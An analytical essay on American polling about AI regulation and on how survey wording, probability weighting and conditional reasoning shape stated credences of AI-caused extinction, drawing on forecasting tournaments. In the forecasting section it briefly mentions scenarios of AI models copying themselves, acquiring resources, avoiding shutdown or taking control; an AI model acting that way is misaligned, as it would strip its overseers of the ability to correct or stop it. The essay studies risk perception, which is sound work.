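Several later polls found majorities of a similar size. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a Rutgers survey from August 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's trend figures (2026) include a question about whether the government is doing enough.

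| Date | Poll | What people supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | Harris-MITRE | Government regulation | 82% |
| Jan 2023 | Monmouth | FDA-style agency | 55% |
| Apr 2023 | Elsey and Moss | FDA-style agency | 70% |
| Apr 2025 | Quinnipiac University Poll | More regulation than the government was providing | 69% |
| Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
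| Mar 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | More regulation than the government was providing | 74% |
| Aug 2026 | Rutgers | Strict regulation because of the risks | 59% |
| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |

The questions differ too much to show a trend across the whole column. The figure for Quinnipiac's repeated question rose by five points in 11 months, a period that ended before the summer's incidents. The 86 per cent in September may reflect a real increase, or only how reasonable "independent safety standards" sounds.

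For most of this period, concern about extinction seems to have been much less common than support for more regulation. The Future of Life Institute quotes a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race. In a Quinnipiac poll a month later, 69 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Unless opinion changed sharply within weeks, many of those who wanted more regulation must have had reasons other than concern about extinction.

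General unease about AI also came early. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent by August 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

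Support for a pause has no clear trend either. It was 51 per cent in Elsey and Moss's survey and 48 per cent in Politico's three years later. The Future of Life Institute found 64 per cent support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two thirds of likely voters backed a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence. That is about 20 points above the Politico figure from the same month, so how a pause is described affects support at least as much as the year does.

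### Jobs, misuse and distrust

Quinnipiac's figures show that some support for AI rules does not depend on fear for human survival. Twenty-five per cent of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI's threat to human survival, but 91 per cent of the whole sample thought it important to establish guardrails for AI. At least 16 per cent of the sample, or nearly two thirds of the unconcerned, must therefore have held both views. The minimum overlap is 11 per cent of the sample for independent safety standards but only 2 per cent for slowing or stopping development, so fear for human survival could explain much more of the support for slowing or stopping.

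Concern about jobs is the most obvious other reason to support precautions. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that people in the AP-NORC poll were about as likely to call protecting workers highly important as keeping AI under human control. A truck driver from rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*. A poll would record his answer on each subject separately, but the driver might not be able to say which worry made him want rules.

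Support for regulating AI has not closely followed fears about jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, while the share who wanted more regulation rose by only five points. The size of the rise in job fears is uncertain, because YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations about jobs between September 2025 and February 2026.

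In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Some people take this as a sign that the public is not really thinking about catastrophe.

But a terrorist using AI to design a plague would also be misuse, and "harm to humanity" covers that at least as naturally as it covers fraud. The answers show whom people fear more, but not how bad they expect the harm to be.

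Distrust of AI companies is widespread. Seventy-four per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78 per cent thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers, and the same share thought they were trying to give themselves more power. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before. Anyone who distrusts the companies has a reason to want independent standards, whatever they believe about extinction. But distrust can also raise a person's credence in catastrophe, because careless companies are more likely to cause one, so it is only partly a rival explanation.

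Democrats and Republicans differ more on the risks of AI than on regulating it. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A month earlier, Rutgers had found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Since late 2024, Republicans had also overtaken Democrats in trusting AI to act in the public interest, yet most Republicans still wanted strict rules. Support for regulation seems to depend less on how dangerous people think AI is than one would expect if danger were the main reason for it.

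The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests the opposite. Respondents rated possible reasons not to develop advanced AI, and the top-rated ones concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute campaigns on these dangers and chose the list, which is a reason for caution. It had also given respondents a short description of "superhuman AI", whereas someone who hears only "AI" may think of a chatbot or workplace software. People may well want rules for superhuman AI because it might kill them, even if they want rules for today's AI because of jobs and fraud.

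### Support at no stated price

Most of these questions let respondents approve of a precaution without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. It is hard to see why anyone would refuse one that required no sacrifice. The break-even probability for such a measure is zero, so support for it is weak evidence of what people would do if the measure required a large sacrifice.

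Quinnipiac did mention a drawback when it asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9 per cent were opposed. But 64 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. If the two samples are alike, at least half of Americans support the standards and would see slower development as a second benefit. Many of the 53 per cent who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives would also see it as a benefit.

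A few pollsters asked about precautions with a more serious drawback. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Rutgers asked respondents to choose between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59 per cent chose strict regulation while 25 per cent chose minimal. Politico offered an alternative to a pause that mentioned the significant benefits of advanced AI, and 48 per cent supported the pause.

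Support is lower where the measure is more drastic or the alternative is more attractive, as one would expect from people who are weighing trade-offs. The comparison is rough, since the three polls differ in their samples, dates and questions. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead of China is important, but it is especially unclear how they would rank safety against competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten rated human control highly important and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, which may mean that safety would rank higher.

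Even these losses would fall on the country as a whole, so a respondent can accept slower innovation without picturing a higher tax bill, a more expensive phone or a parent waiting two more years for a treatment that AI could have found. Opposition to data centres is more personal, and 72 per cent told Quinnipiac that they would oppose one in their community, up from 65 per cent in March. But people who blame data centres for rising electricity prices are trying to avoid higher bills, so their opposition isn't evidence that they would pay for safety.

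Voters have to weigh AI against other issues, because a candidate who is right on AI may be wrong on everything else. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer's incidents. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2 per cent did both. "Don't care" is too harsh, since a voter with a sick child and rising rent already has two other issues to name. Still, the poll suggests that very few of the people who thought extinction likely were ready to put AI ahead of their other concerns.

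By October AI had become a key issue in the midterm elections. Claims Journal attributed this to data centres and the fear of losing jobs.

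## How the wording of a question changes the stated probability

In a survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of college graduates much the same question and got a median of 2 per cent. When it asked the same people in a different way, the median was 1 in 30 million. Because wording can change the answer this much, we should check whether people with low credences have a stable credence before asking why they support strong precautions.

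The Forecasting Research Institute ran its public survey alongside a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) debated the chances of global disasters. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022. For the survey, the institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked them for percentages.

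It then went back to them with ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Median answer for | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
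|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100 caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and at least half the respondents in the second survey thought extinction by AI less likely than a given baby becoming president. But the median for AI remained a similar fraction of the median for all causes, two fifths in the first survey and half in the second. People therefore seem to have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little idea of the absolute size of either.

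The medians don't show how many individuals changed their answers. The median would fall just as far if just over half had first written 2 per cent or less and all of them switched to 1 in 30 million, while everyone else repeated their original figure. In that case the experiment would have identified the people who say "1 or 2 per cent" when they mean almost no chance, and someone who said 20 per cent might really have believed the chance was about that high.

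### Why the figures fell

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen. The examples showed people some very small numbers. But anchoring could also have inflated the original answers, since being asked for a percentage makes people think of the whole numbers from 1 to 99.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that the percentage scale is also too coarse. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. On this view, many respondents already believed that the risk was far below 1 per cent, and the second question let them express it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) gives a practical reason to expect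 this: percentages below 1 per cent need decimals, and "1 in X" may be easier to use.

Or perhaps many respondents had no number in mind, only the thought "very unlikely", and wrote down whatever looked small enough. That might be 1 or 2 on a percentage scale, or the smallest figure on a list of odds.

When the institute removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, several respondents chose the lowest figure on offer. Someone who firmly believed the odds were 1 in 30 million would have no reason to raise that figure because the list was shorter. The result counts against the coarse-scale explanation for those respondents. They may have been anchoring on the listed figures, or using the lowest one to mean "very unlikely". Karger was unsure how to interpret the result, and "several" could be a small part of the sample.

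A more basic limitation is that the institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which caused the drop. A reader of the announcement suggested testing them separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 per cent for lightning. Another would see odds for familiar events only, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. If answers fell only in the first group, the examples would be responsible.

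The examples are a likelier cause than the format, which usually has modest effects on its own. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* does report that people find "1 in 20 people" riskier than "5 per cent". Someone answering in odds might therefore choose a smaller number to sound equally reassuring, and the answers did move in that direction. But *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes weather experiments in which the choice between frequencies and probabilities mattered much less than whether the presentation suited the decision people had to make. These studies concern how people interpret probabilities they are given, and producing one's own may be harder. Even so, it would be very surprising if a change of format alone shifted answers by a factor of 600,000.

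Treating the second set of answers as people's true beliefs would be a mistake. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so an average one has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, which lowers their risk, but nuclear weapons raise it. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes would make humanity more than a thousand times safer than the average mammal species, and few respondents can have had grounds for such confidence.

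### Experts, superforecasters and falling fridges

The tournament's median probabilities of extinction by AI were 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, compared with the public's 2 per cent. Karger thought this should give people pause, since the public's figure had changed so much when the question was asked differently. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second method on experts or superforecasters.

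In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee writing in a personal capacity predicted a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. That sounds right, but even a much smaller effect could be very large. If switching to odds reduced the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, their median would be about 1 in 260,000.

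Technical expertise does not generally protect people from framing effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first of Grace's surveys of AI researchers. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, while others asked for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. Both versions asked for the same forecast, but the choice between them affected the answers to every prediction question. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers, which is a reasonable compromise but does not reveal which version is closer to what respondents believe. They still used both versions in 2023, but gave each participant only one throughout to avoid confusion.

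By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them, and both substantially better than educated members of the public. But these questions covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Success on them doesn't show that anyone can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million.

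To test which wording produces the most accurate estimates, researchers need rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger tried a version of this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

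Here a reference probability raised the estimate and made it more accurate. In the survey, reference probabilities lowered the estimates, and nobody knows whether the lower estimates are more accurate. Rodriguez could also reason that allergies to stings are fairly common, but there is no comparable information about how often AI causes a species to go extinct.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator, was leading a large experiment of this kind. In forecasts collected from a few hundred people, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. The experiment was not among the projects at the top of the institute's research page in March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Until its results are available, there is no good basis for saying which of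 the public's two medians is more accurate.

### An optimist at 15 per cent

An interviewer on a New York Times podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would err on the side of lower risk. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15 per cent.

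Khan presented her figure as optimistic, though it was high enough to justify a halt in the invented example. Rodriguez, by contrast, had been alarmed by estimates of 1 per cent and 6 per cent for extinction from any cause. Someone who heard only Khan's tone would group her with people who think catastrophe unlikely, even though her number alone would put her among the worried.

Lists of stated probabilities make it easy to assume that people who give the same number are equally worried. The *List of p(doom) values* published by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, includes Khan alongside Hinton and Amodei. Even if everyone on it had used the same definition, the list would not show that one person meant 15 per cent as reassurance and another as a warning.

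Khan's support for strict rules may be consistent with her stated probability, even though it seems at odds with calling herself an optimist. A change of wording can also create a mismatch between belief and policy. If a survey respondent answers 2 per cent under one wording and 1 in 30 million under another, the first answer would justify a good deal of safety research and the second almost none.

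### Support that does not follow the number

Even a person with a clear and stable credence may not act on it as the break-even rule requires. Psychologists have found that people give small probabilities more weight in decisions than their size warrants. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated by how much in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), from the choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles. For losses, their formula for the weight of a probability p is

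w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

For a 1 per cent chance, p^0.69 is 0.0417 and (1 − p)^0.69 is 0.9931. They add up to 1.0348, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so people give a 1 per cent chance of a loss about as much weight as they would give a 4 per cent chance if they took probabilities at face value.

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by probability |
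|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | about 1 in 144,000 | 208 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 2% | 6.2% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

A person can be right that the risk is 1 per cent and still choose as if it were 4, so this is different from overestimating the risk. If someone weighted both the original risk and the tenth of it that remains after a halt this way, the halt in the invented example would become attractive at a credence of about 6 per cent instead of 11. Probability weighting could explain why some people with credences below 10 per cent want stronger precautions than the rule recommends.

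The weighting formula could not explain equal support at 2 per cent and at 1 in 30 million, because the weight still falls by a factor of about 9,000 between those probabilities. The lowest row of probabilities is also far outside the range of the evidence, since Tversky and Kahneman's gambles did not involve chances below 1 per cent. In earlier work, they had observed that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events.

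Sunstein's probability neglect is a better candidate explanation for flat support. In an experiment he often cites, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median was $1 for a 1 per cent chance and $18 for a 99 per cent chance, broadly in line with the odds. For a painful electric shock, the medians at the same probabilities were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half. Strong feelings about the shock seemed to make students less sensitive to its probability.

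In polling by Elsey and Moss, support for a pause was higher among people who gave extinction a higher probability, which suggests that people do not neglect probability entirely when they think about extinction. They may still neglect it more than they do with an electric shock, because extinction is more frightening.

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied dread by asking people to rate dozens of hazards on many qualities. *Perception of Risk* (1987) reported that hazards people dreaded also tended to strike them as uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed annual deaths from each hazard.

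Extinction by AI has nearly every quality that Slovic associated with dread. AI is also new and poorly understood, which he found raises perceived risk independently of dread. A voter could therefore want strict rules without considering how likely extinction is. This may be reasonable, since Slovic thought the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether people chose the risk and whether it could kill a great many at once. In the break-even rule, these concerns belong in L, the size of the loss. Dread becomes an error only if it also leads people to support measures that wouldn't work.

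### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A pollster could test whether framing explains the gap by asking a random half of a sample for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X" with the institute's examples, then asking everyone the same policy questions. If the median credence differed by orders of magnitude between the halves but support for precautions was the same, people could not be basing their support on the numbers they stated, and much of the gap would come from how the pollster asked for the credence. If support fell along with the credence, the examples would have changed something that matters to people's decisions.

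The pollster would have a four in five chance of detecting a five-point difference in support with about 1,600 people in each half of the sample. The total of about 3,200 is roughly three times the size of an ordinary national poll.

The choice of policy question would matter, because some precautions have broad support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that 93 per cent of people who think current rules are not strict enough support legal requirements specific to AI, as do 73 per cent of those who think the rules are too strict. Support for a measure like that would probably stay about the same however the credence question was worded, so asking about a costly halt to AI development would be a better test.

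If new wording changed the stated probability but not support for precautions, that could also be because people want rules to address fraud or lost jobs, or because they give little weight to probability when judging a risk (probability neglect). Asking about AI that could not cause a catastrophe would isolate the first explanation. Probability neglect is harder to isolate, but it would help to assign different probabilities for some respondents to assume and see whether their support varied.

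Nobody appears to have tested whether people's beliefs about actions vary with the method used to elicit them. Karger raised the question with Rodriguez and left it open, saying that these beliefs might "vary a lot" or not "vary at all."

The closest thing to a test is the Harvard event, where Kestin and Soares asked the same 89 people the same questions before and after the talk. The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that reducing it should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Both rose, but the cause was an hour of argument and discussion, not a change in wording. The change in credence was also much smaller than the one in the institute's survey, and since 93 per cent had agreed at least somewhat before Soares began, the share who agreed at all could hardly rise.

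## Forecasters who put extinction by 2100 at 0.1 per cent

Some people with very low credences have spent weeks on the question, rather than the few seconds a poll allows. The 2022 forecasting tournament had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and the organisers offered them money for accuracy and for persuading one another. The median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among experts. Both groups thought a lesser disaster more likely, with medians of 2.13 and 12 per cent respectively for AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

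The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few participants changed their minds, so in April and May 2023 it tried again with fewer people and more time.

### Eight weeks of argument

The second attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved these participants. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the sceptics' answers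 do not represent superforecasters in general.

Every participant gave a probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered only human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also read essays arguing for concern, and most questioned outside experts on AI risk.

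| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Each side could state the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Many sceptics thought humanity would die out only if a long chain of things went wrong, and that such chains rarely happen. Many concerned participants agreed that long chains are rare, but thought humanity would need a long chain of things to go right in order to survive.

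The two groups also didn't expect events in the next few years to settle their disagreement. One of the best tests they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1 to 1 per cent if that happened, but gave it only a 1 per cent chance. Learning the answer would, on average, close about 1 percentage point of the 23-point gap between a typical pair with one person from each group.

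Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and researchers who work on aligning AI with human values for the concerned group. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said they would not change their own estimates at all if prominent alignment researchers halved theirs.

The sceptics also disagreed with one another, and their highest final forecast was 20,000 times their lowest. One, who started at 0.000001 per cent, said on a call that there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that it must already be too low. This participant raised it tenfold, later raised it again, and admitted to "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". Tiny probabilities are evidently hard to pin down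 even for people who take great care over them, though the difficulty here is choosing between one in a million and one in a hundred million, and neither would justify much precaution.

Yet many sceptics found their own forecasts worrying. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought governments should respond identically to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Under the invented figures for the break-even rule, both probabilities justify safety research, which is worth its cost at 0.1 per cent, but only the higher one justifies a halt, which requires a risk of about 11 per cent.

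The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12 per cent is barely above the threshold for research. If that risk were their only concern, the sceptics would have little reason to call for strong precautions.

### A narrow outcome

Much of what the sceptics feared fell outside the definition of existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic said 1 per cent, about ten times the figure for an existential catastrophe, while the median concerned participant said 32 per cent. Sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill *everyone*, and a plague that spared a few million people in remote places would not count as extinction.

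At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| AI causes the population to fall below half its 2023 level | 1% | 5% |
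| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI acting without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
| One of the above | 7.6% | 35% |

"Very low" meant that people in the median country would rate their own lives below 4 out of 10. The rating for 2020 to 2022 was 5.7.

A forecaster who puts extinction by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent may also see a 7.6 per cent chance, or about 1 in 13, that AI will ruin life for much of humanity within the century. Most of that probability is for misery, and very little is for death. The sceptics gave twice as much probability as the concerned group to misery through misuse, such as the survey's example of a worldwide surveillance state. The median sceptic therefore has more reason than the median member of the concerned group to support a law against that kind of surveillance.

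The definition also led individual participants to change their forecasts. One sceptic cut a forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after working out that a world economy of under $1 trillion would mean the death of at least 85 per cent of people. A concerned participant went from 65 to 55 per cent after deciding there was about a 10 per cent chance that AI would take control but leave some humans alive. If permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, as it did in Grace and colleagues' survey, this participant's credence hardly changed.

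### A late date

The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. An expectation of slow AI progress therefore does not seem to explain the sceptics' low figure for extinction.

They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics said "never", and some participants did not think such a change would be bad. Sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and businesses and governments to be slow to adopt new systems.

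The gap between the groups shrank when the organisers asked about the wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The bottom row implies that the sceptics see a 30 per cent chance of a bad outcome and the concerned group 40 per cent. The columns don't add up to 100 because each figure is a separate median. In conversation with Rodriguez, Karger concluded that both groups are worried but disagree strongly about the timing.

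That is a fair reading of the table, but it makes the two sides sound closer than they are. For the years before 2100, the sceptics were thinking mostly of misery and the concerned group mostly of extinction, so similar totals could refer to very different futures. Nobody gave a probability for extinction alone after 2100. One sceptic said their view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, which suggests that the 2100 cutoff lowered at least that person's figure.

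The sceptics also spread the risk of the wider set of outcomes thinly over a long period that includes the present, so "late" is not quite the right word for it. A 7.6 per cent chance over the 77 years to 2100 is about 0.1 per cent a year, and 12 per cent over the following century is only slightly more a year. The concerned group placed nearly all of their risk in this century.

### Precautions against a distant danger

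Rodriguez thought the results pointed to "taking lots of the same precautions", with less urgency on one side. That is right only for precautions that, if adopted now, would still have an effect when the danger came.

Safety research done now can help against a distant danger because knowledge lasts, although work on the quirks of today's models may be useless to engineers in 2250. An international inspection body could take decades to set up, which is a reason to start early. If people lose control gradually, decisions they cannot easily undo also matter, such as letting AI run weapons or power grids. Someone who expects AI to gain power over the course of four centuries should still care about each of those decisions.

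Monitoring is also justified, and the sceptics' own reasoning depends on it. They said that theoretical arguments did not persuade them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them. For such evidence to reach them, someone has to look for dangerous behaviour and publish what they find.

A short halt fails. Stopping development for six months would turn a disaster in January 2250 into a disaster in July 2250, unless people used those months for something that lasted. The cost would fall entirely on people alive today, and their descendants, who will know far more about the danger, could still call a halt of their own. (They could not if AI were by then too entrenched to stop, which is another argument for watching the decisions that are hard to undo.)

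All this depends on the sceptics being roughly right about timing, and their forecasts of it have been poor. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems had reached gold-medal standard by 2025.

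A mistake like that weakens the argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI, but not the argument that killing everybody is hard. It still gives sceptics a reason to hedge by preparing now for a halt they don't yet want, in case the danger arrives early. For example, they could work out how inspectors would verify a halt.

### Forecasts that already assume precautions

A low number can also be low *because* the forecaster expects people to take precautions. An overall credence is an average over the policies that the world might adopt, with each policy weighted by how likely it is:

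p = P(policy 1) × P(catastrophe | policy 1) + P(policy 2) × P(catastrophe | policy 2) + …

The upright bar means "given", and the policies must cover every possibility without overlapping.

Suppose someone sees a 70 per cent chance that governments will impose serious safeguards. With the safeguards, this person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent. Without them, it is 10. The overall credence is

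0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%.

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent without safeguards and 1 per cent with them, and is unsure whether they will be adopted, might give a pollster an overall figure of 3.7 per cent. That sounds like a mild worry, but the person believes the safeguards would lower the risk by 9 percentage points, more than twice the figure the pollster records.

Using the wrong figure can reverse a decision. The break-even rule applies to the risk without the precaution, which here is 10 per cent. If the loss is again 10,000 units, and the safeguards cost 600 units and remove nine tenths of the risk, they break even at a risk of 6.7 per cent. A critic who uses 3.7 per cent will therefore reject safeguards that the correct figure would justify.

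The error gets worse as the safeguards become more likely. If the person becomes 95 per cent sure that governments will act, their overall credence falls to 1.45 per cent, though the safeguards would still cut the risk by 9 percentage points. If legislators dropped the bill because 1.45 per cent seemed low, the risk would rise to 10 per cent.

Campaigning for a policy is worth less than the policy itself. A campaign that raised the chance of safeguards from 70 to 80 per cent would cut the overall risk by 0.9 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction from the safeguards themselves. So somebody who supports a law but does nothing to help it pass may simply think it will pass anyway.

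Six of the 11 concerned participants in the collaboration lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them gave the response of governments or the public as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because a slowdown or halt now seemed more likely, citing the shift in public opinion that culminated in the Statement on AI Risk, which had just appeared. This participant had become more confident that a slowdown would happen, but someone who saw only the two numbers might conclude that they now had half as much reason to want one.

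Sceptics also expected people to act against the danger. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, whether because of coordinated decisions, cost or something else, compared with a median of 4 per cent in the concerned group. One sceptic complained that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails", and another thought the concerned group underrated humanity's collective instinct for self-preservation. On this view, a high underlying risk is partly offset because people who see the danger will work together to reduce it.

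That may well be true, and it is a good reason for a low forecast. But it makes no sense as a reason to oppose safeguards, because the rally is supposed to produce them.

### Reading the value of a policy from forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what their credences would be if certain policies were in place by 2030, and used the answers to work out what their credences would be if the policies were not. The medians seem to directly measure each policy's effect.

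| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt of at least six months | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% | 21.8% |
| The US adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 0.10% | 0.14% | 18% | 27.8% |
| The US requires testing before deployment | 0.10% | 0.10% | 21% | 21% |

Taken at face value, the sceptics' forecasts imply that the package of policies removes about 30 per cent of the risk, and the concerned group's forecasts imply 35 per cent. The two sides would then roughly agree about r, the share of the risk removed, and disagree only about p. Mandatory testing would also appear to be worthless.

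Neither conclusion is safe. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants seem to have considered what kind of world would adopt the policy, as well as what the policy would do. Governments are more likely to act when AI already looks dangerous, which can hide most of a policy's benefit.

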